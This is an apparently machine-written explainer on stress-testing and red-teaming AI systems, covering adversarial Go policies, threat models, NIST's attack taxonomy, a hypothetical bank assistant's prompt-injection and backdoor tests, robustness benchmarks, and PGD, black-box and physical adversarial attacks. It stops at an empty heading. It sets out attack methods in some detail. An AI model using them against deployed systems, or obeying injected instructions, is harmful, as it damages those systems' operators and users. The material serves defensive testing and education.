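# Stress-testing AI systems for robustness and security: adversarial inputs, API abuse, third-party models and red teaming before launch

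## What accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Stress testing an AI system means searching for the conditions that make it fail. These include unusual inputs that occur by chance, users who intend harm, stolen access keys, and downloaded components that someone has tampered with. The work draws on ordinary software security and on adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on systems that learn their behaviour from data. Developers usually publish a model's benchmark score, which does not identify the conditions that make the system fail.

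A benchmark is a fixed collection of test inputs with known right answers, and accuracy is the share that the model gets right. If the test inputs are independent draws from some distribution (say, the questions that customers asked last spring), accuracy estimates the probability that the model will get the next draw from that distribution right. The estimate becomes outdated when the distribution changes, which researchers call distribution shift. It can be much less accurate when somebody studies the model before choosing the next input.

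A model that errs on one in every thousand inputs from the distribution D has an accuracy of 99.9%, and ordinary users see an error about once in a thousand questions. An attacker who tries random inputs from D needs about a thousand attempts, on average, to find one that fails, and can then send it repeatedly. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, it will fail on all of the attacker's subsequent traffic, while its accuracy on D remains 99.9%. Testing is less likely to find rarer faults. If a fault affects one input in a million, a test set of 10,000 inputs has roughly a 99% chance of containing no example of it. Attackers may still find such a fault because they seldom search at random.

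Robustness to accidents and security against deliberate attack are different properties, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. An edge case is a rare or extreme input that can occur without anyone intending harm, and its importance depends largely on how often it occurs. An adversarial input is chosen to make the system fail, so how often it would occur naturally hardly matters. The tester needs to know whether any input the attacker can send will cause a failure, and how much effort it takes to find one.

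### Superhuman Go programs and their blind spot

The board game Go, in which two players surround territory with stones, is an unusually clear example because nobody disputes that the best programs are strong on average. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by searching ahead, and players measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines per move.

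Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves in those games. When it looked ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. During play it could only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by luring it into passing too early. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then hard-coded a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all of 1,000 games. When they ran the same kind of training against the patched program, they got a quite different attacker, which leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing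 without search, and 95.7% at 4,096 visits, a setting the researchers consider well above the level of the best human players. Against the unpatched version, it still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed one move before the capture.

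The attack didn't require skill at Go, since human amateurs beat the attacking program. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the program's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones.

Those win rates are for the 2022 version of KataGo. Its developer responded quickly, and from December 2022 started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original ring attacker won none of 50 games at 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the defended networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

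Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, took up the question from there and tried three defences:

- **More training on ring positions.** Against KataGo's December 2023 network, a new ring attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary. Another attacker found an unrelated fault, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, and won 91% at 512 visits. The developer added positions from both to the training data, and a further ring attacker won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.
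- **Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence.** The final network beat every earlier attacker. The last attacker still won 42% at 65,536 visits, and a fresh one, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% at 512 visits. It managed only 4% at 4,096.
- **A different architecture.** The team replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attacker.

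The defences did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found that it was easy to protect against any one fixed attack. Testing with a static attack, which takes no account of the defence, therefore makes a defence look better than it is. An adaptive attack, which is revised in response to the defence, is a harder test. This also applies outside Go. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 trained attackers and found that the strongest attackers against one defence were mostly not the strongest against another.

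*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and more hopeful Go result. Interleaving convolutional and transformer layers cut the attacker's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. This was a static test on 24 games supplied by Wang's team, so it doesn't show how the network would fare against an attacker trained on it. The KataGo project has since released a transformer design. *Transformers are here*, from the analysis service AI Sensei, credits it with stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, which is again a claim about average performance. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Go Magic's undated interview with KataGo's creator, includes ring-shaped groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

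In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer offered an explanation for why the fault lasts. Rings are rare when the program plays itself, so it gets too little data on them, and what it learns from other fights does not carry over well enough. There are also a huge number of possible ring positions, and each attacker settles on only one or two. In the terms used above, rings have almost no weight in D.

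Go may be a special case, as Wang and colleagues concede. At least one result with language models is more encouraging. In *GPT-Red* (2026), models trained against a steadily improving attacker became harder to attack on evaluations held out from the training. But held-out evaluations also cover only attacks that someone selected in advance.

### Threat models

Calling KataGo vulnerable is incomplete without saying to whom. Security engineers specify this with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. In the original ring attack on KataGo, the attacker wanted to win by ordinary play, knew what KataGo's network would output for any position, could make only legal moves, and used about 14% as much computing for training as had gone into KataGo. Changing any of these conditions may change whether KataGo is vulnerable. For example,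 someone who has studied the published games needs only a good grasp of Go and no computing.

Attackers usually try to damage a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality. Integrity means that the system does its job correctly and acts only as it should. Availability means that legitimate users get timely service. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can access private data and the model's inner workings.

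Attackers vary in how much they know about a model and how much access they have to it. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. Gray-box access falls in between. The Go attackers, for example, could run KataGo's network on any board position but could not read its weights. White-box tests are useful for approximating the worst case because the attacker is given so much knowledge and access.

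An attacker's budget consists of queries, computing, money and working time, and a small budget is often enough. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent black-box methods can usually fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. It also describes a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these examples by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using any mathematical methods.

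Testers usually score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts or of attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches the goal. The Go win rates are shares of attempts, with each game counted as one attempt. A rate that counts a task as lost if any attempt on it succeeds is usually higher on the same data, so an attack success rate means little unless the tester states whether it counts attempts or tasks.

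### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2025 to give the field a common vocabulary. They divide AI into predictive systems, which classify or forecast, and generative systems, which produce text, images or other content. They sort attacks by the stage of the system's life in which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They use "privacy" for what security engineers call confidentiality, and the term covers secrets about the model as well as about people.

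| Attack class | What the attacker does | Stage | Property at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictive AI** | | | |
| Data poisoning | Inserts or alters training examples | Training | Availability, integrity |
| Model poisoning | Alters the model's parameters, or adds malicious code as a supplier | Training | Availability, integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | Plants a pattern in training data, then shows it to the finished model | Training and deployment | Integrity |
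| Evasion | Modifies an input so that the prediction changes | Deployment | Integrity |
| Energy-latency | Sends inputs that use up time or energy | Deployment | Availability |
| Inference and reconstruction | Works out facts about the training data from outputs | Deployment | Privacy |
| Model extraction | Works out the model's architecture or parameters | Deployment | Privacy |
| **Generative AI** | | | |
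| Data and model poisoning | Tampers with training data or with a model that others will reuse | Training | Availability, integrity; with a backdoor, also privacy |
| Direct prompting | Types hostile input as the user | Deployment | All three, plus misuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that the model will read | Deployment | Availability, integrity, privacy |

Misuse appears only on the generative side. It covers attempts to get round the restrictions that developers put on harmful uses, and the best-known form is the jailbreak, an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection, in the stricter sense of the term, means instructions placed in content that a model reads, so that it acts for someone other than its user or operator. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and applies the shorter name to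 hostile user prompts too, which is a steady source of confusion when people compare test results. (Anyone who cites NIST's index codes should also check for a revision. In June 2025 the agency flagged an error on the page where the index in the report by Vassilev and colleagues begins.)

The taxonomy doesn't cover inaccuracy that occurs without an adversary. It also excludes conventional hacking of the servers and accounts around a model, which NIST leaves to existing cybersecurity schemes. A company that used the table as its only checklist would therefore miss a leaked password. Companies also have to rely heavily on tests because they lack the security proofs available for some encryption systems. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable guarantee of security, and that defenders adopt most countermeasures because they seem to work.

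### A bank's support assistant

In an invented example, a retail bank downloads an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone may copy, and runs it on its own servers with open-source software packages. The bank uses the model to build an assistant for its app. The assistant answers customers after retrieving passages from the bank's help pages and from letters that customers have uploaded. It also has tools to look up a balance, freeze a card and open a payment dispute. The bank offers the assistant to partner companies through an API, an interface for other programs, and gives each partner a secret key.

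An accuracy test would check whether the assistant quotes the right overdraft fee. That is worth doing, but it is only one of three kinds of testing in *AI security testing*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP. The other two are conventional penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break in, and simulated attacks on the AI itself. These attacks are part of red teaming, a structured effort by people or programs to make a system fail as a real adversary would.

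User text is the most exposed part. A customer might try to jailbreak the assistant or get it to promise an interest rate the bank never offered. Red teamers should send their attacks through the same route customers use, with the production filters on, and repeat each attack because a language model's output varies from run to run. OWASP also advises testing long conversations separately, since a model that refuses a request at first may grant it several turns later.

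A system that retrieves documents needs a prompt-injection test. The tester puts a harmless instruction in a letter, uploads the letter the way a customer would, confirms that the search step finds it, and then checks whether the assistant obeys the instruction. In a separate test that doesn't involve the model, the tester logs in as one customer, queries the document index directly, and checks whether it returns another customer's letters. If it does, the system has failed, even if the assistant would have declined to quote them.

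Testers check the tools by sending forged requests directly to the bank's access controls. If only a sentence in its standing instructions stops the assistant from freezing a stranger's card, an injected instruction may override it. API keys need conventional penetration testing, which covers where keys are stored, who can read them and whether the logs would reveal a theft.

Anyone else can download the same weights, so an attacker can develop attacks with white-box access to their own copy and then try them on the bank's API, which gives only black-box access. The downloaded file may also contain malicious code or hidden behaviour. Testers can check where the file came from and scan it for malicious code, but hidden behaviour is harder to find. OWASP suggests running the acceptance tests again to detect poisoning that has changed how the model behaves. This should catch damage that shows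 on ordinary inputs. A backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, would go undetected unless the test set happened to include the trigger, so testers need to test for backdoors separately.

Like any imported code, the software packages that load and serve the model need checks for known vulnerabilities and tampering, and must come from a source the bank can verify. They also belong in the threat model, because whoever controls that code can alter what the assistant does without changing the weights. OWASP also requires the final report to name every category of threat that nobody tested and to count each gap as a finding.

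## Testing with rare, noisy and shifted inputs

Even without an attacker, a system will receive blurred photographs, misspelled questions and requests from users unlike those in its training data. To find out how it handles them, testers need unusual inputs, which are scarce in their existing data, and a way to tell what the correct output would be. Testing methods differ mainly in how they deal with the second need.

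### Corruption suites

One approach is to take inputs with known labels and damage them with software. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) does this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The resulting test suite, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage, such as sensor noise, motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. A photograph of a dog with artificial snow added still shows a dog, so the original label still applies. Testing a model on the suite gives an error rate for each kind of damage at each severity, 75 in all.

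Fog hides more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network. If E(c,s) is the tested classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(c,s) is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(c,1) + E(c,2) + … + E(c,5)] / [A(c,1) + A(c,2) + … + A(c,5)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values of CE(c), written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, the best of seven networks in the main comparison, scored 76.7. On clean images its error rate was 45% lower than AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so corrupting the images roughly halved its advantage. A relative version of the score subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. By that measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet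 to ResNet, because the newer networks did better on corrupted images largely by doing better on all images.

The average gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, regardless of how often a particular camera is used in snow. It also leaves out any type of damage that nobody has written a program to simulate. Developers can make the test less meaningful by training on the same corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage. Earlier work they cite found that training on one type of blur was not enough for a model to handle other types.

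### Data from new places and times

Real shifts are messier than simulated ones such as added fog. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which each example is tagged with its domain, such as the hospital that produced a tissue slide or the user who wrote a review. Testers can use labelled data from a new domain to compare a model's scores with and without the shift. A tumour detector scored 93.2% on slides from hospitals it had learned from and 70.3% on slides from a new one.

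Some of that gap may not come from shift, since the new hospital's slides might be harder. Where the data allow, Koh and colleagues control for this by training a second model partly on data from the new place and testing both models there. They did this for a program that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields, which is harder where the crop grows densely. A gap remained: the model trained partly on data from the new regions scored 63.3% there, compared with 49.6% for the other model.

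Shift can also mean that the mix of users changes. The usual measure here is worst-group accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups g, of (correct outputs in g) / (inputs in g)

Suppose a test set has 950 messages from native speakers and 50 from second-language writers. The model handles 930 of the native speakers' messages correctly and 20 of the others. Its average accuracy is 950/1,000, or 95%, and its worst-group accuracy is 20/50, or 40%. If second-language writers sent half of all messages, average accuracy would fall to about 69% without any change to the model. In WILDS, a toxic-comment classifier scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on its worst demographic group. The best of three specialised training methods raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%, but the same methods helped little or did some harm on most of the other datasets.

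Worst-group accuracy covers only groups that somebody thought to label. It is also noisy, since chance alone can easily move the figure by seven points when a group has 50 messages. With thousands of groups, the lowest accuracy would mostly reflect bad luck. For product reviews, Koh and colleagues instead reported the model's accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile.

### Does robustness follow from accuracy?

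Researchers disagree about how much robustness needs to be measured separately from accuracy on familiar data. When they plot many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often fall close to a straight line. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) credits a 2021 study by Miller and colleagues with documenting this pattern, called "accuracy on the line". *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that a tester can fit the line, check how closely the points follow it, and then estimate a new model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data. If this worked for every shift, making models more robust would mostly be a matter of making them more accurate on familiar data.

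Results on ImageNet-C partly support the idea. The networks tested rank in nearly the same order by clean error as by mean corruption error (mCE), though ResNet-18 does better on corrupted images than VGG-19, which is more accurate on clean ones.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* reports an exception to the pattern under provenance shift, in which the link between an example's source and its label changes after training. Over five training runs, worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not predict worst-group accuracy on shifted data, but the size of the shift predicted it well. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because five runs that differ only in their random seed probably cover a narrow range of accuracy, which tends to hide a correlation.

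Koh and colleagues kept shifts that caused large drops in accuracy and left out real ones that didn't, including changes of location in a driving dataset, so WILDS cannot show how common large drops are. Even when accuracy under shift closely tracks ordinary accuracy, every model could lose 20 points while their order stayed the same. Ordinary accuracy seems a reasonable first guide when choosing between models for a mild shift, but it's a poor guide to how far accuracy will fall and a worse one to what happens to a small group.

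### Templates and metamorphic tests

Behavioural testing lists the skills a model should have and tests each one separately. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a tool for this called CheckList. The tester writes a sentence with slots, such as a negation, a positive verb and a noun, and supplies words for each slot. The software then generates every combination. The template determines the right answer in advance, so the software can report a failure rate for each skill.

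In 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment analysers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All three failed on at least 90% of sentences in which the writer expected something bad and then reported that it hadn't happened. BERT, a research model, failed on 84.8% of them, although it was 91.5% accurate on film reviews containing a negation. These systems are long out of date, but the gap between BERT's two results is a good argument for testing specific kinds of sentence in this way.

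Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model. Those with CheckList's skill list and templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs each, compared with 2.2 for those without them. Templates still depend on what the tester thinks to ask, and they generate sentences that are simpler than most real messages.

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer. A metamorphic test avoids the problem by changing an input in a known way and checking that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Replacing one city with another in a complaint should leave its sentiment alone, and adding an insult should not make it more positive. Google's 2019 analyser failed 20.8% of the location tests and 34.6% of the tests with added negative phrases. (Ribeiro and colleagues ignored score changes of 0.1 or less.)

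These tests use unlabelled inputs to find inconsistencies in a model's outputs, so a model that is consistently wrong passes every test whose expected result is "no change". They also produce false alarms when a change to an input alters its meaning, so testers need to check their changes before counting failures.

### Pairwise combinations

Two oddities in an input may be harmless alone but cause errors together. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied pairs of meaning-preserving edits to questions for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than single edits did.

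Testing every combination gets expensive quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Suppose the conditions for a text assistant are that a message contains typing errors (A), runs over a page (B), quotes an earlier email (C), is all in capitals (D), mixes languages (E), or includes a table (F), an emoji (G), a date (H), a web link (I) or a negative number (J). There are 45 pairs of conditions with four combinations of values each, 180 in total, and six tests cover all of them:

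| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

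In test 1 every condition is "no", which covers "no, no" for every pair. Each condition is "yes" in three of the other five tests. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five, so each of the ten conditions has a different set. Any two of these sets share at least one test, so every pair is "yes, yes" at least once. Because the sets differ, each condition in a pair is also "yes" in at least one test where the other is "no".

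Pairwise coverage can miss a fault that needs three conditions. Three conditions have eight combinations of values, and six tests can cover at most six. This table has no message that contains typing errors, runs over a page and doesn't quote an email. If the assistant fails only on messages like that, all six tests pass. The table also ignores the order in which a tester applies the changes, and that order made a large difference in Brittlebench. Running each test only once can miss an intermittent fault.

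### Coverage-guided fuzzing

A fuzzer generates strange inputs automatically. The tester supplies some valid examples and a version of the program that records which parts of its code run. The fuzzer changes the examples at random, runs the program on them, and keeps any input that reaches code no earlier input had reached. It then changes the inputs it kept and repeats the process. Over many rounds it reaches rarely used parts of the program, and it reports inputs that cause crashes, hangs or violations of a stated rule.

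Coverage-guided fuzzing suits the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that reads uploaded files or parses the model's tool calls. It suits the model itself less well. A neural network runs much the same arithmetic for every input, so one input may already cover nearly all the code. Researchers have tried counting how many neurons become active instead, but activating a new neuron has no obvious connection with producing a wrong answer. A wrong answer also doesn't crash anything, so a fuzzer will miss it unless the tester adds a rule that the answer breaks. Such rules often come from metamorphic tests.

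### Rewording and typing errors in language models

For language models, testers usually edit the prompt and check whether the answer changes. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes tests that insert, omit, swap or replace characters in randomly chosen words, and separate tests that add stray spaces, capitals and punctuation. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses synonyms and grammatical rearrangements that leave a sentence's truth conditions unchanged.

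*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews early work by Sclar and colleagues, which found performance gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that scoring methods contributed to the variation in accuracy across prompt templates. Evaluation programs often search for an answer in a fixed format, or compare the probabilities a model assigns to each option instead of scoring its written answer. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and used another language model to judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. With this scoring, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates for Gemma-2, a small open-weight model, fell from 0.28 to 0.005 on a set of school science questions.

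That reduction is striking, but the average hides changes in individual answers, because right answers that become wrong and wrong answers that become right can cancel out. When human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 much harder science questions, only 52% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. Some of this inconsistency is probably due to guessing, but it still matters to the users who get the wrong answers.

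Romanou and colleagues measured these reversals by recording whether a model answered each question correctly under each version of the prompt. Their "brittleness score" is the share of the total variance in correctness that lies within questions. Suppose a model always gets one question right and gets another right in half its versions. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.125 lies within questions, so the score is about 67%. Commercial models scored above 25%, and most open-weight models scored about 50%. Each prompt was run only once, so any random variation between runs also counts as brittleness, which makes the scores upper bounds.

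The most harmful word-level edit, such as a typing error or an extra space, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across six multiple-choice benchmarks. It lowered GPT-5's by 9.3 points, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better in normal use. Paraphrasing lowered Opus's accuracy by only 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. A single edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Step-by-step reasoning made Opus more accurate, but its loss under the most harmful word-level edits only shrank from 2.79 points to 2.38.

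So Hua and colleagues may well be right that earlier studies exaggerated the effect of rewording, though typing errors remain a separate problem. Some newer evidence on rewording comes from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which tests whether models choose to attend first to a living being or to an object. One model rewrote 285 prompts, and the researchers kept the 262 rewrites that passed two judges. Four 2026 models showed no statistically reliable change in their choices. The researchers warn that other kinds of rewording might still have an effect.

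### Long inputs

Long inputs can cause errors even when a model finds everything it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems. At 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the original material exactly for 970 of 1,000 problems, but its accuracy had dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space. The effect was uneven among larger models, and GPT-4o lost seven points on school mathematics but one on a general-knowledge test. Asking GPT-4o to recite the relevant facts before answering improved its score on a separate long-input benchmark by up to 4%.

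Those models are old now. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 lists of words about 128,000 tokens long. In one task, the model has to find a run of five words in alphabetical order. The models did quite well on several of the basic tasks, but their accuracy fell steeply when Jain and Velingker made the tasks harder at the same length, for instance by planting runs with a single pair of words out of order. Most models also did much worse when asked for every matching run instead of any one, even though the list still held only one, while Opus improved. A test that varies only the length of the input would miss most of these effects.

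### Confidence and abstention

A model that fails on unusual inputs does less damage if it reports low confidence in those answers. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. To measure calibration error, testers typically group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If only 70 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are right at a new hospital, the gap for that group is 20 points. A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor would then let too many errors through, because its threshold was set using data from before the move to the new hospital.

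*ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that calibration error in image classifiers rose greatly on two shifted datasets, one of microscope images and one of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. Agreement between separately trained models still helped predict which models would be more accurate on the shifted data, and a tester can measure agreement without labels.

Another safeguard is a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on the answer. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares such detectors across 56 image classifiers. Detection improved as the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary inputs rose to about 76%, the level of a standard ResNet-50, and got worse above that. Replacing a classifier with a more accurate one can weaken the detector, so testers should check the two together after every upgrade.

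A language model can also abstain in words. *AbstentionBench* (2025) accepts "I don't know" or a reply that points out what is wrong with the question. Its title reports that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), these models represent internally whether a problem has a solution, but often fail to abstain when it doesn't. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) found that explicit permission to abstain, combined with step-by-step reasoning, helped stronger models more than small ones. Testers should therefore use the instructions the model will have in production. They should also include answerable questions, because otherwise a model that declined everything would get a perfect score.

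## Computing adversarial inputs for classifiers

The snow and blur in ImageNet-C are the same for every model. An attacker who can measure how a particular classifier responds to each pixel can cause errors with a far smaller change, by computing the most damaging one for that classifier and photograph. Researchers have studied such attacks mainly on image classifiers, where a "small change" is easy to define.

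### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a classifier with weights θ on an input x whose right label is y. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier gives the right label less probability. Developers train the classifier by adjusting θ to lower the loss. An attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a change δ to the input that raises it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

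The limit ε (epsilon) is meant to keep the change small enough that the correct label stays the same. Researchers usually measure the size of the change with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker can spread across many pixels or concentrate in a few.

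Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a stated limit. Testers cannot try every allowed alteration, so they run an attack and count the inputs the classifier still labels correctly. A better attack might have fooled the classifier on more of them, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

A linear classifier shows why small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and accepts the input if the total is positive. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.05 lowers those with positive weights and raises the rest. The score falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5, so an input that scored 0.3 drops to −0.2. If the attacker instead moved each feature up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score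 would typically shift by about √1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.016. The deliberate shift grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. Tests with random noise therefore reveal little about attacks on inputs with many features.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel's value by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits. They also trained neural networks on randomly perturbed digits, but these networks still misclassified at least 86% of adversarial digits.

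They thought neural networks were vulnerable for the same reason, because a network behaves almost linearly close to any input. That explanation is in some doubt, though the attacks work whether or not it is correct. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many of the separate linear pieces that make up the network's function. The network is therefore not strictly linear in that region, although neighbouring pieces could still have similar slopes.

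### Projected gradient descent

Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On a curved function one long step can overshoot, so later attacks take many short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), the basis for both testing and training. Its update rule is

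xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings the result back within the limit. With an ℓ∞ limit, an attack runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, with the weights fixed.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range of brightness.
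5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising, then start again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

For example, a pixel might have an original brightness of 100, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2. If the random start puts it at 103 and its gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

The loss has many local peaks, so PGD could get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack 100,000 times on each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that higher isolated peaks might exist.

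The same calculation is used in a defence called adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the current network and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. In effect, the developer chooses θ to minimise the average of the highest loss the attacker can cause. With a seven-step attack, each weight update takes eight gradient computations instead of one. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 46% accuracy against PGD attacks limited to changes of 8 brightness levels out of 255.

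### Attacks without the weights

PGD needs white-box access. An attacker without it can still find harmful changes, at a cost that depends on what the system returns.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Weights and gradients | Follows the gradient uphill |
| Transfer | A similar model of the attacker's own; no queries to the target | Runs PGD on the similar model and sends the result to the target |
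| Score-based | Queries that return probabilities | Makes trial changes and keeps those that lower the right label's probability |
| Decision-based | Queries that return only a label | Starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while the label stays wrong |
| Physical | A place in front of the camera, and a model or queries to design the object | Prints or builds something that the camera will misread |

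Transfer works because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, but its success rate varies. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial digits made on an adversarially trained network fooled an ordinary one 40.9% of the time, while those made on the ordinary network fooled the trained one only 19.6% of the time. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 64% accurate under transfer attacks, 18 points higher than under PGD. A company that tested only with transferred images would therefore have substantially overestimated the network's security against an attacker who had the weights.

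Score-based attacks can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a full estimate with two queries per value takes 6,144 queries. Attackers usually save queries by changing many values together or by using random search. Decision-based attacks get less information from each query because most small changes don't alter the label. Returning only a label therefore slows an attack but doesn't make the classifier more robust.

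### Patches and printed objects

An attacker in the street can't set pixel values directly. The usual approach is to change a small area without any limit on how much, for example by putting a printed patch on a sign. The patch has to work from different distances and angles, in different light, and after a printer has altered its colours. To design one, the attacker draws random transformations t, such as rotations and changes of brightness, and maximises the average loss over them:

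maximise the average over t of L(θ, t(x + δ), y)

The gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, so each PGD step averages the gradients over a sample of transformations. Researchers used this method, called expectation over transformation, to design a 3D-printed toy turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from a wide range of angles.

Some physical attacks are much cruder. The security company McAfee made a Tesla with an older Mobileye camera system drive 50 miles per hour over the limit by putting a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed-limit sign.

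### Gradient masking

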